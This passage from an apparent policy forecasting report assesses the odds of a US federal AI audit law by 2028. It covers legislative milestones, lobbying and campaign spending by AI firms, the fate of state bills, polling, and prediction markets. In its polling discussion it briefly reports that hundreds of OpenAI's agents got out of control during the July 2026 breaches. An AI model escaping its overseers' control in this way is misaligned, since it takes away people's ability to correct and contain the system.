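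Most of that probability is for a law that combines an audit with some power to block models, because the leading proposals tend to include both. The chance that a federal examination is completed by the end of 2028 is much smaller, perhaps 3 percent. The FRONTIER Act allows a year for hiring auditors, so Congress would have to pass it by about the middle of 2027 to meet that date. A law that relied on the NSA's existing staff could produce an examination sooner.

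Several events will show whether the estimate is too low or too high:

- **December 2026:** Congress votes on the defence bill. If the chip measures survive to the end, members will have passed AI restrictions despite heavy lobbying.
- **January 2027:** Lori Trahan can reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's name on the new version would be a very good sign, and four Republican senators backing a companion bill would be a better one.
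- **About 1 February 2027:** The White House task force's recommendations are due. A request for a law on audits or incident reports would weaken the case that Trump will veto one.
- **Mid-April 2027:** The Democrats' first 100 days end. By then it should be clear whether their leaders have settled the committee dispute.
- **August 2027:** Congress leaves for its summer recess. If neither Cantwell's committee nor its House counterpart has approved a bill by then, a law in 2027 is unlikely.
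- **December 2027:** Congress should be finishing the next defence bill, probably the best opportunity before the presidential primaries.
- **November and December 2028:** Congress returns after the election with one last defence bill to pass. Members who are leaving may feel freer to compromise, but a newly elected president could persuade either party to wait.

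## What does the AI industry want, and how often does it prevail?

Different parts of the AI industry want different things from AI law. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for some mandatory rules, several wealthy investors have paid to keep rules light, Nvidia mostly wants to export chips, and trade groups want a single national standard. When companies have fought an AI bill, the most common result has been a weaker law. They have also stopped one important bill and lost several fights outright.

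### Developers that ask for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. In March 2025 it had proposed regulatory relief in exchange for working with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state AI laws, which they said would create a patchwork. OpenAI's positions are not necessarily inconsistent, because a national law could also free it from state ones. But OpenAI has since endorsed the emerging state framework, so it may now care more about uniform rules than about cancelling state laws.

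Three days after OpenAI's call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but the pledges are still level 1 oversight because either company could withdraw its own.

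Employees have also pressed their companies, including through an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The clearest sign of their influence came at OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give a second $25 million to a political group that favours light regulation. After many employees objected, he told staff that he no longer intended to, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

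Lobbying records are a poor check on what companies say in public. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act and on export controls in the AI Overwatch Act. OpenAI reported discussing cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). As Exame points out, listing a subject doesn't reveal whether a company supports or opposes a particular provision. A company could publicly call for mandatory testing while privately asking for a narrower definition of "frontier model", and its filing wouldn't show the difference.

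Developers also have a commercial reason to want rules. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that companies were trying to prevent tougher regulation and to shape the rules for testing and releasing models. Shaping the rules became more urgent after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, because companies could plan around a statute more easily than around sudden orders.

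### Investors and companies that oppose strict rules

The best-funded opponent of strict rules is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

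OpenAI says it has no affiliation with the network. Altman made no donations himself but defended those who did, saying that if competitors used money against OpenAI, "we have to be able to fight back" (Birnbaum (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*). OpenAI's president had paid for campaigns against people who wrote AI regulation, and a senator who heard the company ask for regulation in September could reasonably wonder why.

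Meta concentrated its political spending on the states. It put $45 million into a committee that can work in several states and $20 million into one for California (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). The committees later returned $25 million of this, mostly in July and August, and Meta described the refunds only as "adjustments" (The Daily Beast, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

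### Chip makers and trade groups

Nvidia's main concern has been selling chips to China. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to about $5 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump loosened the export restrictions in July 2025 and again in December. The timing suggests that Nvidia's campaign helped, although Trump also arranged for the government to receive a share of the sales. Congress has been harder to persuade, and leaders of both chambers approved new chip restrictions for this year's defence bill. An audit law would affect Nvidia less directly, but the company would sell fewer chips if oversight slowed the training of new models.

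CCIA, the trade group that has led much of the fight against state laws, lost in Connecticut. It opposed SB 5 at a hearing on 4 March 2026, and on 7 May its state policy manager asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

CCIA doesn't reject audits in principle. Its president, Matt Schruers, suggested in December that lawmakers draw on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, so that companies could document their compliance objectively (Keith). That would resolve his complaint that nobody has defined what an AI audit measures, but international standards often take several years to negotiate.

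### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA expects preemption to save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, published the estimate in November 2025.

The federal government collects roughly 17 percent of national output in taxes, so $561 billion in extra revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output, a little under 1 percent of everything the United States is likely to produce from 2026 to 2035. The estimate therefore assumes that state AI laws would reduce national output by nearly 1 percent over the decade. If they reduced it by a tenth as much, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

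State laws could have some effect of this kind if, for example, a hospital delayed buying a diagnostic tool because it did not know which rules applied. But laws on frontier models cover a few very large developers and do not regulate the hospital. The estimate also predates the Illinois audit law by eight months, so it cannot include a measured cost of those audits. A fair comparison would subtract the value of any harm that state laws prevent. Floor preemption would also save less than a complete ban on state rules.

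### How much the companies spend on lobbying

The large established companies still spend the most on lobbying. In 2025, Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent $16.6 million, and Microsoft spent $10.1 million, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. OpenAI spent $3 million. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

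Both developers have since increased their spending. Anthropic spent $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 and $2.1 million in the third quarter, passing its 2025 total with three months left in the year. OpenAI spent $2.2 million and $1.5 million over the same periods. Issue One found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together employed 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

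These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies. Meta spends eight times as much as Anthropic overall, but its lobbying also covers children's safety and privacy, so the totals don't show how the two companies compare in spending to influence the rules for frontier models.

### Campaign money in 2026

The main opponent of Leading the Future is Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go towards elections, but this condition matters less if the gift pays for other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the AI industry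 supports.

| Group | Money received | Money spent | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $125 million by its own account | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won |
| Public First | $80 million for its nonprofit arm | More than $63 million by its own account | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Meta's two main committees | $65 million, of which they returned $25 million | $2.6 million on five California legislative campaigns, among others | At least three of those five candidates won |
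| Guardrails Alliance | Not listed here | More than $1 million against two House candidates | Both lost |

The totals for Congress come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and those for Guardrails Alliance from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. These totals are larger than the $79 million in the writer Molly White's tracker of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, probably because the groups also spent on state races, issue advertising and staff.

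Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but this doesn't mean that opposing regulation was the better strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how a super PAC can inflate its record by supporting candidates who would win without its help. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent heavily on safe seats in the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

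The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that most of the money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham was already in trouble. The money didn't rescue a weak campaign in a very good year for Democrats, but her defeat doesn't show whether it helped or hurt her.

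Alex Bores's loss in a Democratic primary in June is similarly hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI law, both won House seats with Public First's support.

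Even a winning candidate may not vote as a donor hopes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI.

Technology money was more successful in races for California's legislature. Companies and investors spent at least $50 million on them, and at least nine Democrats with business support won seats, according to CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026). In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million against Ada Briceño, a labour leader, and for her Democratic rival, who advanced. Most voters pay less attention to state primaries than to Senate races, so advertising may change more votes in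 the primaries. California will matter if it follows its new registry of AI auditors with a law requiring developers to hire an auditor. But the largest political committees say they don't campaign on specific issues, so nobody can yet tell how the new members would vote on such a bill.

### What happened to the contested measures

SB 1047, Wiener's first frontier AI bill, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, two years before Illinois's requirement begins. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The veto is the strongest US example of an industry victory over independent oversight.

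| Measure | Industry's position | Outcome | Was the text weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | Vetoed | Yes: it lost a new state regulator but kept its audits |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic supported it; trade groups opposed it | Signed | Yes: it lost yearly audits planned for 2030 |
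| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups opposed it | Signed | Yes: it lost a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and its top fine fell from $30 million to $3 million |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Most large companies and trade groups wanted it; Anthropic opposed it | Senate removed it | Yes: a failed compromise cut ten years to five |
| Colorado AI Act (2024–26) | Many businesses opposed it, and xAI sued | Replaced before it took effect | Yes: it lost safety and testing duties |
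| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | CCIA opposed it | Signed | Unclear, but two earlier AI bills had failed in the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | OpenAI has endorsed the wider state framework | Signed | The audits survived, starting in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Divided; CCIA did not join the groups that praised it | In committee | Not so far: the November rewrite would strengthen it |

Industry opponents of regulation got everything they wanted only on SB 1047. They failed to block SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 5, but the first two passed without provisions that would have mattered a great deal to independent oversight. SB 53's original audit clause would have given California level 2 oversight starting in 2030. New York's original RAISE Act would have come closer to level 4, because it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

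### Does industry support help a law or weaken it?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are the best available comparison because the same senator wrote both bills and the same governor decided on them, a year apart. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which most leading developers opposed, and signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. This fits the view that a law is more likely to pass when part of the industry supports it, since a governor who worries about driving companies away can point to one that wants the bill.

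But SB 53 was also a much milder bill, and Newsom had meanwhile commissioned an expert report that recommended more transparency. Industry support seems to help a bill pass, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Connecticut enacted SB 5 despite CCIA's opposition, and Congress has still not passed the DNA screening rules that the synthetic DNA industry wants.

The argument that industry support weakens a law rests on the removal of audits from SB 53. Critics could say that Anthropic's endorsement made a law without audits look like sufficient regulation. But Anthropic may have endorsed the bill because it was already weak, since companies find it easier to endorse a law that requires little of them. Legislators may have removed the audits to satisfy the governor or the trade groups, without any request from Anthropic. A weak first law may also make a stronger one easier to pass, as Illinois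 enacted audits by very large majorities after two states had enacted similar laws without them.

Advocates had already argued about how much to give up for the industry's support. In October 2025, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI. They expected the industry's super PACs to weaken the advocates' position. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that there was little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections, and that advocates should offer preemption only on the subjects a federal law would cover. The 2026 results favour Hashim's view of the super PACs, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act came close to the bargain he proposed.

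A compromise is more likely on audits than on a power to block models. The White House accord already commits six companies to outside auditors, while a blocking order could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Many AI leaders now see a role for governments in supervising development, AP reports, but it's unclear how much oversight they would accept. Companies that support a level 2 law could still oppose one at level 4.

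### Why wins and losses are a poor measure of influence

Most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. Only about 2 percent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law, so a lobbyist who opposed every one would have gotten the result they wanted about 98 percent of the time. A new law needs the approval of both chambers and the president, so its opponents only have to block it at one point. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

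The record also omits bills that nobody introduced. Senator Bernie Sanders said in June that the industry had $300 million ready to use against any member of Congress who objected to its plans. If a representative drops a planned audit bill because of that threat, the industry has prevailed, but the record doesn't include it. The election may have made the threat less convincing. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members now fear voters who want safeguards more than they fear industry spending.

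Companies can also get credit for results that others caused. The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 for reasons of its own, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of industry power. Companies may choose to fight bills that were likely to fail anyway, as Fairshake picks candidates who were likely to win.

We would learn more from watching how a company's specific requests change a bill's text. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could offer a chance to do this in 2027. OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for mandatory rules will be more credible if they publicly support a version that keeps both its licensed verifiers and stronger state laws. If they endorse the bill only after the verifiers are removed, sceptics will have a much better case.

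## Does public support for regulation turn into law?

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation of AI, but this is only weak evidence that Congress will soon pass an oversight law. Most Americans were already worried about AI in 2023, and no federal oversight law followed. In 2026, more voters came to see AI as an important issue, although it still ranks far below the cost of living.

Polls can measure whether people agree with a proposal, how much they care about the issue, and whether it changes their vote. Politicians can fairly safely ignore a view that most people hold if few of them care much about it or vote on it.

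### Support for regulation and outside checks

In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In early October, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports, a firm that conservatives often cite, got a similar result in September. Its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation at nearly two-thirds.

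Republican voters matter most here, because an oversight law would need the votes of at least four Republican senators. Navigator found that 61 percent of Republicans favour more regulation. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports the same figure, as does the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) for Republicans in Georgia. The questions differed, so the exact match is a coincidence, but a clear majority of Republican voters seem to want more regulation.

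Support is even higher for independent checks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent backed letting the federal government block risky ones. These proposals roughly match levels 3 and 4. The survey came out on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, so the breach can't explain the result. In late September, Quinnipiac University found 86 percent support for making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

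People agree much less about who should oversee AI. Navigator let people name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate it. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 percent and AI companies with 21 percent. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, voters split between the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). But MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The answer evidently depends on the options the pollster offers. A senator cannot learn from these results whether voters would accept an auditor that the developer hires and pays.

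The best figures on preemption come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, 20 percent would let states make their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar state rules. The institute, which favours regulation, stresses that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But by the same figures, 66 percent would either bar state rules now or let federal rules replace them later. The poll is good evidence that voters oppose a moratorium with no federal rules to replace state ones, like the one proposed in 2025. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would oppose replacing state audits with federal ones, as in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

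The table details the main polls and one from Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), which a progressive campaign group commissioned.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Navigator Research | Early October 2026 | Registered voters | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more |
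| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI? | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government do more, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% yes |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development? | 86% in favour |
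| Verasight | Published 13 July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review before deployment? | 89% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems? | 86% in favour |
| Demand Progress | Published October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should companies be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them"? | 76% yes |

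### Wording and sponsors

The question asked seems to affect poll results more than the sponsor does. Voters gave Navigator and Rasmussen similar answers, while results within a single poll can differ by more than 20 points. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). Many people must have said both were important, so a senator who has to choose between passing an audit law and heeding a warning about China learns little from either figure.

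Most of these questions mention a benefit of regulation but no drawback. Quinnipiac did mention slower development, but many respondents would not have seen that as a drawback, since 77 percent wanted to slow or pause development anyway. Gallup also found in 2025 that Americans preferred safety rules even if development slowed. A harder test of support would describe a particular bill and its opponents' best arguments, then ask respondents whether they support it.

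Wording also affects the reasons people give for their views. In March 2026, 65 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. As reasons, 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words, and only 10 percent mentioned utility costs. The two surveys may not have counted quite the same people, but most of the gap probably comes from how they asked, because people readily agree with reasons they would not have thought to mention.

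### Before and after the July breaches

A few pollsters asked the same question before and after the public learned of the breaches.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| Put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7%, December 2025 | 11% in August, 16% in September, 21% in October |
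| Oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 |
| Oppose using AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| Think AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |

The six-point rise in support for regulation is probably real but small. Navigator Research polled 1,000 registered voters in December (*Navigator Update*, 2025). If the October sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of around four points.

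Surprisingly, about as many voters thought AI could get out of control in October 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had done so, as in August 2025. The figure was much the same in May 2023, when Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* reported that 61 percent of adults thought AI could threaten civilisation. The breaches seem to have persuaded few new people that AI is dangerous, but they may have made people who already thought so care more.

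Even that is uncertain, because AI's importance rose only four points between December and August, then another ten by October. The autumn also brought new disclosures, warnings from AI companies' own leaders and an election campaign with many arguments about data centres. Attitudes to AI had begun to worsen well before July 2026. In July 2025, 48 percent of registered voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 28 percent thought they were bad. By March 2026, each view had 39 percent support, according to Napolitan News Service (2026).

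YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that the breaches reassured people.

### How much voters care

In Navigator's poll, 21 percent of respondents chose AI, level with crime and taxes. But 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent chose jobs and the economy, and 41 percent chose health care. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), based on a July survey of 3,554 adults, also found that far more voters wanted candidates to discuss the economy than any other subject.

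A September poll of 1,502 registered voters is more discouraging for advocates. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues. The result is credible partly because it was inconvenient for the poll's sponsor, a new group founded by RAISE Act co-author Alex Bores.

Voters seem to care far more about AI when a poll asks about it alone than when it asks them to rank issues. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people will call a plan unimportant when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. Rankings are a better guide to what Congress will spend its time on.

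### Did AI change votes in November?

NBC's exit poll asked voters how much data centres, and possibly AI, mattered to their vote for Congress. Twenty-three percent called the subject "crucial" and 33 percent called it a "major" factor, which gives the widely reported 56 percent. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as one about data centres, while Crowell & Moring describe it as covering AI and data centres together, so it isn't clear how much of the response was about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most crucial issue.

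Exit polls also can't show that an issue changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres could truthfully call them a major factor even if she would have voted Democratic anyway. The August survey provides better evidence, because opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted their candidate's view.

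The ballot measures are stronger evidence, because people voted on the subject itself. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry lost every one except in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers give different totals. Communities that put such a measure on the ballot were probably more hostile to data centres than most, but the results are so one-sided that they are hard to dismiss.

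Lau and colleagues' suggestion that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy seems too strong when applied to frontier safety. In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental harm and 15 percent cited their quality of life, while only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. These concerns do overlap with distrust of AI, since CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose local data centres. But a politician can satisfy someone worried about water and power bills without sending an examiner into any AI company. The House tried roughly this approach with its September bill on the cost of grid upgrades.

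It is also unclear which party would gain from passing an oversight law. Rasmussen gives Democrats a significant advantage on AI, but in the AP-NORC poll about four in ten adults trusted neither party on it.

### Does majority opinion change policy?

The best-known study of this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of high-income people, and the positions of major interest groups. After accounting for the other two groups, they found that the views of middle-income people had almost no measurable effect.

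Critics have challenged this finding. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that middle-income and high-income majorities agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Bashir (2015) argued that the original statistical method tends to understate the influence of ordinary citizens.

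A less famous result matters more for AI. Even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 43 percent of the time. At a steady rate, about 25 percent of those changes would have happened within two years, which is close to the 20 percent chance, estimated from vote counts, of a federal oversight law by the end of 2028. The comparison is rough, and the true figure for a new law is probably lower than 25 percent, because some of the changes needed only a presidential decision and senators use the filibuster more often now.

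In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 issues and found that state policy matched the majority view only about half the time. Policy followed opinion more closely on prominent issues, so the chance of AI regulation may depend on how important voters consider AI as well as on how many want it regulated.

### Background checks on gun buyers

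In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls soon found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, about the same share that now supports independent review of AI models. In April 2013, 54 senators voted to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales, six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Congress did not expand the checks until June 2022, after another school massacre, and that law still left out most private sales.

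Support also shrank when people voted on a specific proposal. In 2016 Nevada approved background checks on most private gun sales with just over 50 percent of the vote, and Maine rejected a similar measure. Opponents had campaigned against the details, which pollsters had barely mentioned. Support for an AI audit law could also fall if the industry spent heavily against it.

But guns are probably a pessimistic comparison. Millions of gun owners care intensely about gun control and vote on it, while few voters seem to care as much about protecting AI companies from auditors. The companies are also divided among themselves.

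Advocates are now trying to make voters care more. AP reports that in December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt frontier AI development. The freeze movement won most of the state referendums it fought in 1982, and the House passed a freeze resolution the next year, but no freeze became law.

### How much weight the polls deserve

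Polls should move this forecast by only a few percentage points. Senators already know that voters want AI regulated, so an estimate based on how senators are likely to vote already reflects much of that opinion. Raising the estimate because 89 percent of adults support independent review would count the same evidence twice.

An increase in how much voters care about AI would deserve more weight than another survey showing that Americans want guardrails. Republican senators would have a much stronger reason to break with the president if the share of Republicans who put AI among their top five issues came close to 41 percent, the share of all voters who now choose health care. A poll would also deserve more weight if it showed that most Republican primary voters still backed a specific audit bill after hearing the case against it.

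## What do prediction markets and forecasting platforms say?

Forecasters have mostly thought a federal AI safety law unlikely. In June and July 2026, they put the chance of one that year at 9 to 21 percent, depending on the platform and the definition. In autumn 2025, they put the chance of mandatory safety checks before January 2029 at 25 percent. These figures deserve little weight here because few people traded on most of the questions, some of their rules leave out audits, and every figure dates from July 2026 or earlier. None of the questions is about whether oversight or a major incident will come first.

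### Reading a price or a crowd forecast as a probability

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet real money on events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 17 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 17 percent expects to profit by buying it. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower can buy the opposite contract for about 83 cents. Their trades should move the price towards roughly the average of their opinions, weighted by how much they bet, so people usually read a price of 17 cents as a 17 percent chance.

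The price is only a rough guide to the probability, partly because a bet ties up money until the deadline. Suppose a trader is certain that a law will fail but could earn 3 percent elsewhere by the same date. She has no reason to pay more than about 97 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the law fails, so the price of a contract that pays $1 if it passes may never drop below 3 cents. This distortion is larger when the deadline is further away.

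Forecasters on the site Metaculus enter probabilities instead of betting. The site combines these into one figure and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) has a combined forecast of 10 percent, with roughly the middle half of forecasters between 8 and 15 percent. The think tank RAND also pools people's estimates through its RAND Forecasting Initiative. Manifold works like an exchange but uses play money, so a careless bet loses no real money.

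The people who know most about a bill often can't trade on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate barred senators and their staff from prediction markets in April 2026. Kalshi also bars anyone with important non-public information about the outcome from trading, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* These rules are fair to other traders, but they make prices less likely to reflect, for example, a private promise by four Republican senators to support an audit law.

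### The forecasts

Exchange prices for an AI law in 2026 fell between mid-March and early June. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* reports that Kalshi's contract fell from 32 percent in mid-March to 17 percent on 3 June. A similar contract fell from 28 percent in mid-May, according to Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, to 9 percent on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Some decline is normal because less time remains for a law to pass.

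The longest-dated forecast of federal rules, for mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029, also fell. It was 35 percent in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and 25 percent by November, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025).

Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, lists a contract on whether the federal government will remove public access to a major model. The Metaculus question *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) covers what developers will do in practice. On Manifold, *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* covers mandatory audits, and *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) covers federal laws that override state ones.

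| Question | Platform | Forecast | Forecasters or money traded | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation becomes law by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi | 32%, mid-March 2026; 17%, 3 June 2026 | $7,123 by 3 June | A federal law that bans large language models or limits their training, use or export |
| AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 28%, mid-May 2026; 9%, 3 June 2026 | $99,437 by 3 June | A federal law that bans models or their release, limits training or use, or requires human oversight of AI systems |
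| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | 21%, 26 July 2026 | 820 forecasters | A new federal safety requirement on private companies, based on a model's general capability |
| Government removes public access to a major model by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | 44%, early July 2026 | Not listed | Any formal federal action with that effect, including export controls |
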